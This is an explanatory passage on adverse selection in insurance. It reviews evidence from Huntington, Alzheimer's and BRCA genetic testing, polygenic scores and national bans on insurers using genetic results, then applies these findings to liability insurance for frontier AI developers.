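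The model implies that, below the threshold, buyers as a group are better off if the insurer doesn't see their test results, because high-risk buyers gain more from the shared price than the others lose. Above the threshold, ordinary buyers have already stopped buying cover and high-risk buyers already pay their full price, so showing the insurer the results would let ordinary people buy cover again without raising anyone else's price.

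### A randomised trial of Alzheimer's testing

Few genetic tests are as conclusive as the one for Huntington disease. The best-known genetic marker for Alzheimer's disease is e4, a variant of the APOE gene that about 15% of people carry. One copy raises the risk two- to threefold, and two copies raise it fifteenfold or more in white populations. Even so, many carriers never develop the disease, and many patients don't have the variant.

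*Genetic Testing For Alzheimer's Disease And Its Impact On Insurance Purchasing Behavior* (Zick, Mathews and colleagues, 2005) reports on a randomised trial involving adult children of Alzheimer's patients. Counsellors gave one group estimates of their lifetime risk based only on sex and family history, which ranged from 18% to 29%. The other group also learned their APOE result, and their estimates ranged from 13% to 57%. Insurers saw none of this information. Of the 162 participants, 148 had complete enough data for the analysis.

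The table shows how many people changed their long-term care insurance, or planned to, in the following year. The exact percentages come from a later systematic review, *Psychological, behavioral and social effects of disclosing Alzheimer's disease biomarkers*.

| | Told they carry e4 (48 people) | Told they do not (54 people) | Not told (46 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed long-term care insurance | 16.7% | 1.9% | 4.4% |
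| Planned to change it | 45.8% | 22.2% | 32.6% |

The first row represents eight people, one person and two people. With so few, a handful of different decisions could have changed the result.

According to the study's abstract, people who tested positive were 5.76 times as likely to change their long-term care insurance as those who were not told. This figure is an odds ratio, which compares odds rather than probabilities, and it is adjusted for age, education and other factors. Before adjustment, the percentage who made a change was just under four times as high among those who tested positive.

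Zick and colleagues call the finding "only suggestive". The adjusted comparison had a p-value of 0.0511, and when they checked it by repeatedly resampling their data, the range of plausible results included no effect.

The participants were also unusual. They were well educated, and almost 20% already had long-term care insurance, compared with 7% of Americans aged 65 and over at the time. Each had a parent with the disease and a guarantee of confidentiality, so they had more reason than most people to act on a result. But the researchers followed them for only a year, and someone who learns of a risk at 45 may not think about nursing homes until 60.

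The trial found no significant differences in changes to health, life or disability insurance. Zick and colleagues explain that employers usually provide health insurance without assessing each person's risk, and that disability insurance does little for an illness that usually begins in old age. By then, most people have raised their children and paid off their mortgage, so they need life insurance less. The trial was too small to rule out a modest effect on any of these types of insurance.

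A second trial gave every participant their APOE result. *Genetic Testing For Alzheimer's And Long-Term Care Insurance* (Taylor, Cook-Deegan and colleagues, 2010) compared e4 carriers with people who had two copies of the most common variant, which carries an average risk. It estimated the probability of increasing long-term care cover, or planning to, at 23.7% for the carriers and 8.7% for the others. The odds ratio was 2.31 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 4.81), based on 253 people.

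This supports the first trial's result in a larger group of new participants. But it counts plans as well as changes people made, and plans are a poor guide to behaviour. In the first trial, nearly half of the carriers planned to change their cover, but only a sixth did so within the year. The systematic review also cites a survey in which 76% of people said they would get long-term care insurance if they tested positive.

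The effect may also be limited to people who seek out a test. According to the review, further analysis of the second trial found that carriers intended to change their cover only if they had approached the researchers themselves, rather than being recruited. *Associations between self-referral and health behavior responses to genetic risk information* notes that most studies of genetic tests for common diseases find little change in health behaviour, though Alzheimer's testing is an exception. An insurer could therefore face strong adverse selection from people who seek out a test and very little from people whose doctor offers one.

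### Breast cancer genes and life insurance

The evidence on life insurance is less clear. Some rare mutations in the BRCA genes greatly increase a woman's risk of breast cancer. *Life Insurance and Breast Cancer Risk Assessment* (Armstrong, Weber and colleagues, 2003) examined adverse selection, women's decisions about testing, and discrimination by insurers. Zick and colleagues cite this study and one from 2000 on whether women bought more life insurance after learning that they had a BRCA1 mutation, and describe the results as mixed. Oster and colleagues describe the wider research on genetic risk and insurance purchases in similar terms, and add that the samples were small.

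There are also theoretical reasons to expect a less consistent response for life insurance. A life insurer pays only if the woman dies, and treatment may prevent a cancer from killing her. Oster and colleagues point out that a carrier of the Huntington disease mutation is more likely to die early, which makes life insurance better value, but also expects a shorter career and expensive years of disability. This changes how much the carrier can spare for premiums and may offset the reason to buy. With long-term care insurance, the mutation mainly changes the chance of needing the benefit.

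### Scores that combine a million variants

Most common diseases depend on many genetic variants, each with a small effect. A polygenic index predicts a person's risk by adding up these effects, often across a million or more variants. Researchers estimate the effects by comparing the DNA of large numbers of people with and without the disease. Larger studies give more precise estimates, so the indexes improve as genetic databases grow.

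Azevedo and colleagues studied in 2026 how these scores could affect critical illness insurance, which pays a lump sum when a doctor diagnoses a listed disease. They used genetic data and health records from UK Biobank, a research database of about 500,000 volunteers, and considered an insurer that could not see the scores.

In the simplest example, a man buys a policy at 35 that pays $100,000 if he gets prostate cancer by 65. The insurer asks about family history, weight, smoking and similar facts, and puts everyone whose risk is within 25% of the average into a standard class. The average risk in this class is about 5.2%, so the policy costs the insurer roughly $5,200 per man, ignoring interest and running costs.

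The table shows how the men's estimates of their own risk would vary if they also knew their polygenic index. Percentiles rank the men in a class from least to most risky. For a man at the 80th percentile, the last column gives Hendren's implicit tax, which is the extra cost of sharing a policy with riskier buyers.

| What the men know | Risk at the 20th percentile | Risk at the 80th percentile | Implicit tax |
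|---|---|---|---|
| Only what the insurer knows | 4.4% | 6.1% | 6.3% |
| Today's score as well | 2.1% | 7.7% | 59.8% |
| A future score, cautious estimate | 1.2% | 8.2% | 86.8% |
| A future score, highest estimate | Almost 0% | 5.6% | 426.9% |

With today's score, the man at the 20th percentile would learn that the policy is worth about $2,100 to him, far less than it costs. The man at the 80th percentile would value it at $7,700. But the riskiest fifth of the class have an average risk of nearly 12%, so a policy sold only to them would be expensive even for the man at the 80th percentile. The implicit tax of 59.8% is within the range that Hendren found in markets that had collapsed.

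In the last row, the risk at the 80th percentile is lower than before because the score is so accurate. Most men would learn that they are fairly safe, and a small group would learn that they are in serious danger. The riskiest fifth would have an average risk of about 24%.

The future scores are projections. Today's prostate cancer score explains 9.9% of the variation in men's underlying risk. The cautious estimate assumes a future score will explain 18%, which is how much researchers can already attribute to common genetic variants by comparing unrelated people. The highest estimate assumes 57%, based on how much more alike identical twins are than non-identical twins. Azevedo and colleagues do not predict when scores will become this accurate.

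Real critical illness policies typically cover 20 to 50 conditions. This makes them harder to exploit than a policy for prostate cancer alone, because a man with a high risk of one disease may have a low risk of another. Azevedo and colleagues therefore also modelled a policy for each sex that covers six diseases, including common cancers, coronary artery disease and type 2 diabetes.

| Policy | Today's score | Future score, cautious estimate | Future score, highest estimate |
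|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease only | 17.9% | 64.9% | 134.2% |
| Breast cancer only | 36.9% | 57.5% | 109.8% |
| Six diseases, men | 30.8% | 54.4% | 243.9% |
| Six diseases, women | 26.7% | 45.6% | 145.6% |

Azevedo and colleagues describe selection as noticeable with today's scores and potentially crippling with future ones. "Noticeable" fits the single-disease policies better than the six-disease policies people usually buy. For the six-disease policies, the implicit taxes with today's scores are within Hendren's range for working markets, even though the calculation assumes that every buyer knows their score. With future scores, the taxes reach the level of collapsed markets.

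The implicit tax doesn't account for how much buyers dislike risk, so Azevedo and colleagues also built a small model of supply and demand. It uses a different dataset and covers only heart conditions. They set it up so that 30% of people buy insurance when nobody has a score. The share falls to 21.4% with today's scores and to zero with either version of the future scores. They warn that other models could give different results.

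UK Biobank participants do not know their own scores, so Azevedo and colleagues measured how much people could know about their risk, not how much insurance they bought. Their calculations assume that buyers correctly combine their score with everything else they know about their health. The Huntington and Alzheimer's studies suggest that many would not act on what they learned. The market has shown no sign of a crisis so far. In a recent industry survey, all the American companies reported critical illness claims at or below the level they expected, which is consistent with few buyers having scores.

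The results also apply only to people of European ancestry, because researchers do not yet have good scores for other groups. The calculations assume that everyone buys at 35 and keeps the policy until 65, although many customers cancel. According to UK Biobank, Azevedo began another project in February 2026 to estimate how accurate present and future scores could be for many conditions.

### Why some tests matter more to insurers than others

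A test causes more adverse selection when the policy pays for the event that the test predicts. The first Alzheimer's trial gives the best evidence, because the same people, with the same results, made significantly more changes only to their long-term care insurance. Comparing separate studies is less reliable because the Huntington study measured who owned insurance, while the Alzheimer's trials measured actual and planned changes over about a year.

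Even for long-term care insurance, an APOE result only weakly predicts claims. Taylor and colleagues followed about 2,000 older people in North Carolina and estimated that 12.7% of e4 carriers entered a nursing home, compared with 10.1% of people with average genetic risk. Other research had found that e4 multiplied the odds of Alzheimer's disease by 4.6. The link to nursing homes is much weaker because people enter them for many other reasons, and some people with a high risk of Alzheimer's die of something else first. An insurer could therefore sell many more policies to carriers without a similar rise in claims per policy. Critical illness insurers are less protected because their policies pay on diagnosis.

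A test's accuracy matters too, but only to the extent that it adds to what the insurer already knows. For coronary artery disease, ordinary facts such as age, weight and blood pressure explain 36.8% of the variation in underlying risk, and today's polygenic index adds one percentage point. For prostate cancer, ordinary facts explain 22.9% and the index adds 8.3 points. This helps explain why the implicit tax is more than three times as high for prostate cancer as for coronary artery disease.

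The effect on the whole market depends on how many people know their risk. Huntington carriers respond strongly, but they are too rare to affect the price of long-term care insurance. BRCA mutations are also rare, and Azevedo and colleagues note that insurers can often detect the risk from medical records or family history. Polygenic indexes could have a much larger effect because they can be calculated for anyone. Tens of millions of people have bought home DNA tests to explore their ancestry, and the leading companies now also sell disease scores, often for less than $150. Britain's National Health Service has begun trials that aim to tell millions of patients their scores.

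People may not take a genetic test even if it is cheap. Only 5% to 10% of people at risk of Huntington disease choose to be tested, partly because there is no cure and they fear they could not live with a bad result. People may be more willing to learn their risk of cancer or heart disease, since they can do something about it. Azevedo and colleagues find that if only 10% of buyers knew their genetic risk scores, there would be little adverse selection however accurate the scores became. If 50% knew their scores, the implicit tax on a policy covering six diseases would be just below the range for collapsed markets under the cautious estimate of future accuracy, and within that range under the highest estimate.

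## What happened where insurers were barred from using genetic tests?

Several countries bar insurers from demanding genetic test results that applicants may know. These rules create the conditions for adverse selection. Governments knowingly accept that risk so that people don't avoid useful tests or go without insurance because of genes they inherited.

### Four countries' rules

The UK relies on a voluntary agreement between the government and the Association of British Insurers (ABI), whose members must follow it. Insurers can use the results of diagnostic tests, which help to explain a patient's existing symptoms. Predictive tests estimate a healthy person's future risk, and insurers can ask for only one such result, the test for Huntington disease, and only from people applying for more than £500,000 of life insurance in total. The UK government's *Code on Genetic Testing and Insurance*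 (2026), a review published in March, kept this rule.

Canada's Genetic Non-Discrimination Act of 2017 is stricter. It prohibits anyone from requiring a person to take a genetic test, or to reveal the result of one, as a condition of a contract, and it makes no exception for large policies.

The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 covers only health insurance and employment, so federal law still lets life, disability and long-term care insurers use genetic results. Some states have added their own limits, but most of these require the applicant's consent or an actuarial justification instead of banning the practice, according to Yanes, Tiller and colleagues (*Future implications of polygenic risk scores for life insurance underwriting*, 2024).

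Australia recently moved from an industry rule to a law. A parliamentary committee recommended a ban in 2018, and life insurers responded in July 2019 with their own moratorium, which let them ask for any relevant test result when an applicant wanted more than A$500,000 of death cover or A$200,000 of critical illness cover. No court could enforce the moratorium, and the government did not supervise it.

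Australia's Parliament passed a ban in April 2026. *Genetic testing ban for life insurers now in force* (Cueto, 2026) reports that it took effect on October 8, with penalties of up to A$1.65 million. The ban has no financial threshold, and the government will review it after five years. Regulation Tomorrow's *Protecting genetic information is no joke* (2026) explains that insurers cannot ask whether applicants or their relatives have taken a genetic test or plan to. Even requesting an applicant's full medical records could break the law, because the records might mention a test. An applicant who keeps a result secret does not breach the duty of disclosure.

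The table shows when a life insurer can demand a result from a healthy applicant.

| Rules | BRCA result (breast cancer risk) | Huntington result |
|---|---|---|
| UK code | Never | Above £500,000 |
| Canada's 2017 act | Never | Never |
| US federal law | At any amount | At any amount |
| Australian moratorium, 2019 to 2026 | Above A$500,000 | Above A$500,000 |
| Australian law since October 2026 | Never | Never |

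### What insurers can still learn

Insurers can still learn about some genetic risks under these rules. British insurers can ask about family history, which *Genomics and Insurance in the United Kingdom* (Dixon, Horton and colleagues, 2024) describes as an indirect genetic test. The Australian law also lets insurers use the name of a disease that a doctor has diagnosed in a relative. An insurer that knows an applicant's father had Huntington disease already knows about the applicant's 50% risk, so the hidden test result matters less.

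Applicants in both countries can also choose to disclose favourable results. In the UK, a negative test can offset a worrying family history and lower the premium. In Australia, an insurer can use a result that the applicant offers, with written consent, as long as it does not disadvantage the applicant.

This exception could weaken the protection as more people get tested. Suppose 100 people who each have a parent with Huntington disease apply for life insurance, and 50 of them carry the mutation. If 10 have taken the test, about five will have good results to show. Of the 95 who show nothing, 53% are carriers, so the insurer learns very little from their silence. If 90 have taken the test, about 45 will show good results, and 91% of the remaining 55 are carriers. An insurer could then charge everyone with that family history and no result almost as much as a known carrier, without requiring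 a test. The effect is small for now because few people at risk choose to be tested.

### Why the forecasts disagreed

While parliament was considering the act, Canada's privacy commissioner asked two experts to model its effect on life and health insurance. Both expected the effect to be negligible in the medium term, according to Yanes and colleagues. The actuary Angus Macdonald and his colleagues also predicted small effects from their models, but the Canadian actuary Robert Howard predicted large ones.

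Such forecasts depend mainly on how many genetic carriers take a test, how many of those then buy insurance, and how much cover they can buy. An example shows how much these assumptions can change the forecast.

Suppose 1% of a population of 100,000 carry a mutation that raises their chance of dying during a 20-year policy from 5% to 20%. Among people who don't know that they carry it, 40% buy $250,000 of life insurance. If insurers can see test results, they charge known carriers a separate, higher price. If the law forbids this, everyone pays the same price. The last column shows how much more ordinary customers then pay. (All the figures are hypothetical, and the insurer charges only enough to cover its claims.)

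| Carriers who test | Tested carriers who buy | Cover each of them buys | Increase in the ordinary price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | $250,000 | 0.4% |
| 80% | 50% | $250,000 | 3% |
| 80% | 90% | $250,000 | 5% |
| 80% | 90% | $500,000 | 10% |
| 80% | 90% | $1 million | 20% |

The mutation is equally common and dangerous in every row, yet the increase in the last row is more than 50 times the increase in the first. In the last row, known carriers hold about 7% of all cover and account for 22% of the claims. The true increase could be larger, because the example assumes that no ordinary customers leave when the price goes up.

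The last two rows also show why a financial threshold is useful to insurers. If insurers could ask for the test result on policies above $500,000, and carriers therefore bought no more than that, prices would rise by 10% instead of 20%. Most customers would never notice the threshold, since 93% of new British life policies in 2024 were below £500,000. That share is down from the 95% reported in *‘Limited evidence’ that consumer genetic testing triggers insurance buying* (Simons, 2022), and it will probably keep falling if the threshold stays the same while house prices and wages rise.

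The first row is probably closer to the present than the last row, because many people in the Huntington and Alzheimer's studies did not buy more insurance after testing positive.

The example also assumes that carriers remain four times as likely to die. Treatment could narrow that gap. The UK government review mentions an early trial of a gene therapy that slowed Huntington disease by an average of 75% over three years. If such treatments work, insurers will lose less when applicants hide a positive result.

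Polygenic indexes could push the market the other way if many people learn their scores. Neither of the studies for the Canadian commissioner modelled them. Yanes and colleagues doubt that the scores will affect the market substantially, partly because they are much less conclusive than tests for single mutations. That doubt is reasonable for today's scores, but less so for the more accurate ones that Azevedo and colleagues projected.

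### What has happened in the market

The UK has the longest record of the four countries, having had a version of its current agreement since 2001. British insurers can ask the government to add other tests to the list, but none has applied in more than 20 years. According to the UK government's review, insurers remain largely content with the code and feel sufficiently protected against customers who know more about their own risk than the insurer does.

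The insurers' silence is useful evidence because they have a financial reason to complain if the code is costing them money. But an application would be unpopular, and at least four independent experts would have to review it. Insurers might accept a modest loss to avoid a public argument about penalising women with BRCA mutations. Their silence suggests that the losses have not been severe, but it doesn't rule out smaller ones.

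The ABI also commissioned research from the Cambridge Centre for Health Services Research, which found limited evidence that genetic tests influence decisions to buy insurance. According to Simons, the ABI warned that a lack of evidence for adverse selection does not prove that it isn't happening.

The official statistics cannot be used to measure adverse selection. British insurers received 2,700 predictive test results in 2024, up from 1,410 in 2010, but they have to ignore most of these. Adverse selection comes from people who don't disclose their results, and Dixon and colleagues point out that the annual reports cannot show how many people chose not to declare a genetic risk. To measure the effect on insurers, researchers would need to compare claims by people who had bad results when they bought their policies with claims by similar customers without such results.

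Even good claims data would take a long time to show a problem. British life policies can last 50 years or more, and insurers cannot change the terms of most of them after they start. A 35-year-old who hid a positive test in 2018 might not die until the 2040s. A few years without problems after a ban are therefore little guide to its eventual cost. The British record is longer, but far fewer people had genetic tests when it began.

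Canada's act is newer. In 2021, Tiller, McInerney-Leo and colleagues noted in *Study protocol* that nobody had yet studied what Canadian consumers knew about the act or how insurers had treated them since it passed. The American act doesn't apply to life or long-term care insurance, so it can't show how a ban affects them.

Some insurers have not used genetic results even where the law allows it. The American long-term care application forms that Oster and colleagues reviewed did not ask for them. Japan has no rules on the subject, but its insurers say they refrain from using genetic information. Iida and Muto surveyed 100 employees of Japanese insurers and interviewed nine of them for *Japanese insurers’ attitudes toward adverse selection and genetic discrimination* (2020). Seven of the nine did not think adverse selection had been a significant problem, because it was not affecting profits.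 One said a large insurer can spread the risk over many customers and products.

However, six of the nine saw a high risk of adverse selection in large policies and thought insurers should be able to use genetic tests for them in future. This fits the example, in which the size of carriers' policies strongly affected the price. But the interviews are weak evidence about actual losses. The researchers recruited people at a training workshop on genetics and ethics, and only three of the 100 survey respondents worked in underwriting.

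Australia's ban is too new to have affected claims. Life insurers welcomed it because customers could now take tests with confidence, according to *Genetic testing laws pass parliament* (Bavin, 2026). The parliamentary committee had concluded in 2018 that the industry was overstating the danger of adverse selection. An insurer that expected a 20% rise in claims would be unlikely to welcome the law, although it might see little point in opposing a popular measure that had already passed.

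The available evidence fits forecasts of small effects better than forecasts of large ones, at least while few people know their genetic risk. But it consists mostly of surveys and insurers' own accounts, and it includes no comparison of claims or prices before and after a ban.

### Do insurers really treat people worse because of their genes?

One argument for a ban is that insurers would otherwise misuse the test results. In *Genetic discrimination and life insurance* (2013), Joly, Ngueng Feze and Simard reviewed 33 studies from two decades. Fourteen concluded that genetic discrimination existed and was a concern, 16 that it existed but was rare, and three found no evidence of it. Individual cases were real, but most of the studies relied on people's own accounts and only eight described any process for checking them, so the review could not establish how common discrimination was.

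Some of the treatment people complain about is accurate pricing, such as a higher life insurance premium for someone with the Huntington mutation. Other cases are harder to defend. In an Australian survey from before the moratorium, 32 people with no history of the relevant disease reported trouble getting insurance even though they had taken steps to lower their risk. An insurer that ignores those steps charges too much and gives people less financial reason to take them.

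### Does fear of insurers stop people from testing?

Many studies examine whether people fear how insurers will use a test result, but fewer count the people who refuse a test for that reason. In an American survey of more than 1,000 doctors and nurse practitioners, which Tiller and colleagues cite, 75% believed that patients would not pursue testing because they feared discrimination. That figure measures what clinicians expected patients to do. A more concrete effect was that 11% said such concerns justified not referring patients to genetics services.

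Studies of people who turned down research come closer to measuring behaviour:

- In MedSeq, an American study that put genetic results in participants' medical records, 25% of those who declined gave fear of insurance discrimination as their main reason.
- Fewer than 7% of the parents invited to join BabySeq, an American study of sick newborns, took part. Some of those who refused mentioned insurance as one of their reasons.
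- Canadian senators heard that more than a third of families with very sick children had declined a free study because of such fears.

The MedSeq figure is a quarter of the people who declined, not of everyone invited. If half of those invited had declined, insurance would have been the main reason for one in eight of them all. The BabySeq figure doesn't show how many parents would have joined without the insurance problem, since they also had a sick baby to look after. The Canadian figure comes from evidence given in support of a bill, so it deserves more caution than a published study. All three figures also concern research, which usually offers participants less direct benefit than a test their doctor recommends.

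The figure for ordinary medical care is much lower. In Denmark, where insurers cannot ask about genetic risk, health professionals reported that insurance came up in more than 5% of consultations and stopped a test in about 1 in 200 cases. The low figure could mean that the ban works, or that fear of insurers was never a major reason to refuse a medical test. The figure probably misses some of the people who were most afraid, because they never made an appointment.

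A ban can reassure only people who have heard of it. Tiller, Bakshi and colleagues (2023), in *Community concerns about genetic discrimination in life insurance persist in Australia*, surveyed 367 people who had taken or could take a genetic test. Of the 340 who answered whether they had heard of the industry's moratorium, only 54 had. Of those 54, 42 said it had no influence on whether they took a test, five said it had a moderate influence and seven a significant one.

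This survey is not strong evidence that the moratorium failed. Most respondents who gave a date had been tested before the moratorium began, so it could not have influenced their decision. Patient groups helped recruit the sample, and 89% of respondents had already taken a test, so the survey includes very few people whom fear might have kept from testing.

American research also suggests that awareness of the law matters. Researchers asked genetic counsellors in 2000, and again in 2014, what they would do if they might have inherited a risk of cancer. In 2014, after the 2008 act, counsellors were more comfortable giving their personal details when taking a test. Counsellors know the law because it is part of their job, but in another survey, fewer than 20% of the general public had heard of it.

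Some people fear consequences that the law already rules out or that are unlikely. Rensink, Schermer and Bolt (2026), in *Personalized health predictions challenge existing insurance frameworks*, report that many people at genetic risk in the Netherlands worry that a bad result could prevent them from getting a mortgage, though this may not be true. Clearer information might help them more than a stricter ban would.

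People may also fear that insurers will penalise them just for taking a test. In 1987, British insurers began asking life insurance applicants whether they had taken an HIV test. Dixon and colleagues recount the worry that this question would put people off testing, whatever their result, and so help the virus spread. The new Australian law addresses this by protecting the fact that someone has taken a test as well as the result.

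Some people in the UK reportedly still delay predictive tests because of insurance, even after more than two decades of almost complete protection. The government describes this evidence as anecdotal. It has promised to find out how many people are reluctant to take tests or join research because of insurance, and how this affects their health, before it reviews the code again in 2028.

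## Which genetic findings carry over to AI developers?

Research on genetic testing offers three findings that might apply to AI developers. People who learn they are at high risk often buy more insurance against that risk. The market survives this as long as few buyers have such knowledge. Some people also avoid tests because they fear what insurers will do with the results, though apparently few do when the test is part of their medical care. Whether each finding applies to developers depends on the conditions that produced it.

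### Would a developer act on a bad result?

Oster and colleagues studied Huntington disease because people at risk had a lot of private information that researchers could observe and that was worth acting on. The genetic test is conclusive, most carriers eventually need the care that long-term care insurance covers, and insurers charged the same price whatever the test result.

Most people with the Huntington mutation end up in a nursing home, so they can plan for it. A developer learns much less from an evaluation. In the earlier example, a test showing that a model could attack power grids raised the estimated chance of a covered loss from 0.2% to 0.9% a year. This makes the policy 4.5 times as valuable, but the developer still has a 99.1% chance of a claim-free year. Its managers could believe the test result and still reasonably bet that nothing will happen.

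People who carry a disease gene buy long-term care insurance for their own benefit, whereas liability insurance pays the victims. A developer that would go bankrupt anyway after a large damages award has little reason to buy more cover when an evaluation goes badly. A company like Anthropic has more reason to, because it would otherwise have to pay the damages itself.

Companies may drop insurance more readily than people do when its price rises. Trout describes companies as typically risk-neutral, meaning they care about the average cost of a risk and won't pay extra for certainty. In the five-developer example, each safe developer would pay up to $7 million to insure an expected loss of $5 million. A risk-neutral developer would pay no more than $5 million, so it would leave as soon as the price rose above that. If developers are risk-neutral and trust their own tests, the market would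 collapse even more easily than in the example.

But companies buy insurance for reasons unrelated to how risky they are. Trout notes that large companies buy it partly for the insurer's help with preventing losses and handling claims. A policy can also reassure investors. A developer with good test results might keep an overpriced policy for these reasons, which would help keep the market from collapsing.

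The person who receives a genetic result usually decides whether to buy the policy, but at an AI developer, engineers run the evaluations and a risk manager arranges the insurance. A bad result therefore affects the purchase only if somebody tells the risk manager.

### What companies do with inside knowledge

Directors' and officers' insurance provides closer evidence, because it is liability cover that companies buy and managers may know things that affect its value. *Managerial Opportunism?* (Chalmers, Dann and Harford, 2002) studied 72 American companies that went public between 1992 and 1996. Managers who know that the shares are overpriced can expect lawsuits when the price falls, so they have a reason to buy more cover before the sale. Shares in the companies that bought more cover did perform significantly worse over the next three years.

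Chalmers and colleagues call opportunism by managers only "one plausible interpretation". A company in a risky business might buy a lot of cover and later do badly without its managers hiding anything. Boyer (2012), in *Insurer Information, Insiders and Initial Public Offering*, adds that all 72 companies had insurance and had bought it through the same broker, which could bias the result.

What the insurers knew also matters for adverse selection. Boyer examined Canadian companies that went public from 1996 onwards, including some without insurance, and found that those that paid a higher premium per dollar of cover had lower returns and more volatile share prices in their first year. Boyer and Stern (2014) report the same pattern in *D&O insurance and IPO performance*.

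The insurers had therefore recognised at least part of the risk and charged for it. D&O underwriters use written applications, public accounts and interviews with senior managers, and Boyer believes that very little remains hidden from the underwriters. If so, the American managers may have known something that investors did not, but their insurers may have known it too. When worried managers buy more cover, it is adverse selection only if the price does not reflect the risk that worries them.

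Boyer's earlier work on Canadian companies, *Is the Demand for Corporate Insurance a Habit?*, found no evidence of opportunism. A company's decision the year before best predicted how much D&O cover it bought, and the company's finances and governance appeared to make no difference. Habit probably influences a company less when it is about to go public and has to rethink its cover.

D&O insurance protects managers' own money, so they have a stronger personal motive to buy it than to insure the company against a blackout. Anthropic's planned share sale is the kind of event that Chalmers and colleagues studied. But most American companies do not publish the details of their D&O policies, so outsiders probably won't know whether Anthropic's managers bought unusually large cover.

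Banks provide a more direct test of who chooses to buy insurance. Kansas ran a deposit insurance scheme for banks from 1909 to 1929 and made membership voluntary to answer the objection that careful banks would have to protect the depositors of risky ones. Wheelock and Kumbhakar (1995), in *Which Banks Choose Deposit Insurance?*, found that risk-prone banks were the most likely to join when the scheme began. The insurance could not yet have caused their risk-taking.

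This is good evidence that risky companies seek out cover, but it doesn't show that the banks knew more about their own risk than the insurer did. If a scheme charges careful and reckless banks the same price, the reckless ones have more reason to join, even when everybody knows which banks are reckless.

The evidence from cyber insurance is weaker. *Ahead of the Breach* (Oyima-Antseleve, 2023), a working paper, compares publicly traded American companies with and without cyber cover. After adjustment for size, debt and other characteristics, the insured companies had about 2.6 times the odds of a data breach. The estimate uses only 547 observations, and the 95% confidence interval runs from almost no difference to odds more than six times as high.

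The paper uses companies' annual reports to infer which ones had insurance. A company counted as insured if its report said so, or if a cybersecurity term appeared within ten words of "insurance". A warning that the company's insurance might not cover a hack could meet that definition. Companies that worry about attacks may also write more about insurance, whether or not they have bought it.

Even if insured companies suffer more breaches, the cause could be moral hazard instead of adverse selection. Oyima-Antseleve suspects that companies substitute insurance for security spending. But the paper has to estimate that spending from broad accounting categories, and it found no statistically significant difference between insured and uninsured companies in how their spending varied with their risk.

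Insurers are also corporate buyers, because they buy reinsurance and know more about their own policies than the reinsurer does. Yan and Hong (2015) tested whether buying more reinsurance was associated with higher losses between 1995 and 2000. They found this pattern in car liability and home insurance but not in product liability, which is the closest of the three to a developer's liability for its models. That is mildly reassuring, although product claims can take years to emerge.

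In *Adverse Selection in Reinsurance Markets*, Garven, Hilliard and Grace found that American insurers between 1993 and 2012 bought more reinsurance and were more profitable the longer they had dealt with their reinsurer. This fits the idea that a reinsurer gradually learns what it is covering, though reinsurers may also keep their best customers for longer. A developer that renewed with one insurer every year could build up similar trust, but its models would keep changing.

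Mixed results like these are common in research on insurance. *Testing for Adverse Selection*, a review of such studies, reports that riskier customers hold more cover in some markets but not in others, and sometimes only in particular groups of policies within a market. For companies, the Kansas banks are the best evidence that risk affects who buys. None of these studies observed a company changing its cover after a bad test result, whereas the Huntington study could observe this in people.

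### One developer in five

A life insurer can absorb the losses from a few customers who conceal genetic risks because it has so many other customers. About one person in 10,000 carries the Huntington mutation, so a million randomly chosen customers would include about 100 carriers. Polygenic scores have not noticeably harmed critical illness insurance, and Azevedo and colleagues consider this consistent with how few people take genetic tests.

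Frontier developers have neither protection. Laws in California and the EU require the largest ones to assess their models, so an insurer should expect nearly all of them to have private results. If there are five developers, one dangerous developer makes up 20% of the market.

In Oster and colleagues' model, insurers stopped insuring ordinary customers once between 2.5% and 3% of people knew that they were at high risk. A single company would make up 2.5% of the market if there were 40 developers, and more if there were fewer. That threshold comes from long-term care insurance and would not be the same for AI. In the five-developer example, the safe companies stay as long as dangerous ones make up no more than about 13% of the group. No developer would leave if one in eight were dangerous, but all the safe ones would leave if one in seven were.

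Averages are also much less useful in such a small group. Suppose each buyer has an independent 20% chance of being dangerous. Among a million buyers, the dangerous share would almost certainly be between 19.9% and 20.1%, so the insurer would know what mix to expect. The table shows what could happen with five developers, with the same expected losses as before ($5 million for a safe developer and $20 million for a dangerous one).

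| Dangerous developers out of five | Chance | Break-even price for each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | $5 million |
| One | 41% | $8 million |
| Two or more | 26% | $11 million or more |

An insurer that charged the average price of $8 million would be right less than half the time, even though it knew exactly how likely each developer was to be dangerous. It couldn't rely on later customers to correct the error, because there would be so few of them.

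In practice the developers' risks are probably not independent, since rivals often gain the same abilities within months. If all five were dangerous, there would be no safe ones to drive out of the market. The insurer would be undercharging all of them, and at a premium of $8 million each it would lose an average of $60 million a year. Genetic studies offer little guidance here, because no population consists entirely of Huntington carriers.

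One advantage of a small market is that an AI insurer with five applicants could spend weeks examining each one, which a life insurer with a million applicants can't do. It could interview the engineers who ran the evaluations as well as the managers who want the policy. Many life insurers also lack genetic results because the law or an industry code stops them from asking. An AI insurer is generally free to ask for evaluation results, so some of the information gap would exist only because it chose not to ask.

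### Would fear of insurers stop the tests?

A healthy person can decline a predictive genetic test without breaking any rule, but a large developer has less freedom to skip assessments because the law requires some and its own safety policy may require others. If it skipped a test to keep its premium down, its engineers would also lose information they need about what the model can do before they release it.

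A developer also has less to fear from the insurer than a person does. A person with a bad genetic result may have trouble buying affordable life insurance for decades. By the earlier calculation, a developer with $2 billion in assets would pay only about $9,000 to avoid uncertainty about its premium. It has more reason to fear being refused cover, and still more to fear that an evaluation result will help someone win a lawsuit against it, which could happen even if no insurer saw the result.

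However, a developer, unlike a patient, can run the test half-heartedly. A laboratory that looks for the Huntington mutation will get nearly the same result however much it wants to find it, whereas the result of a capability evaluation depends on how hard the testers try. Suppose a model would succeed in 5% of attempts at a simulated attack. If the testers make ten attempts, they have a 60% chance of seeing no successes. If they make 100, the chance is below 1%. In either case, the developer could truthfully report that it had run the test.

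Fear of disclosure is therefore more likely to make evaluations shallow than to prevent them. This agrees with the cybersecurity interviews, in which most people doubted that companies avoid security assessments but several lawyers admitted to softening the reports. Companies can also withhold details after a loss. The Geneva Association (2026) says that cyber policyholders may not want to give insurers all the information they need to assess a loss, because it could reveal commercially sensitive data. Nobody has measured how often AI developers do either of these things.

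### A risk that the developer chooses

A Huntington carrier who is charged more for insurance can't get rid of the mutation, but a developer whose dangerous model costs more to insure can respond by making it safer. The developer chooses what to train its models to do, how thoroughly to test them and who can use them.

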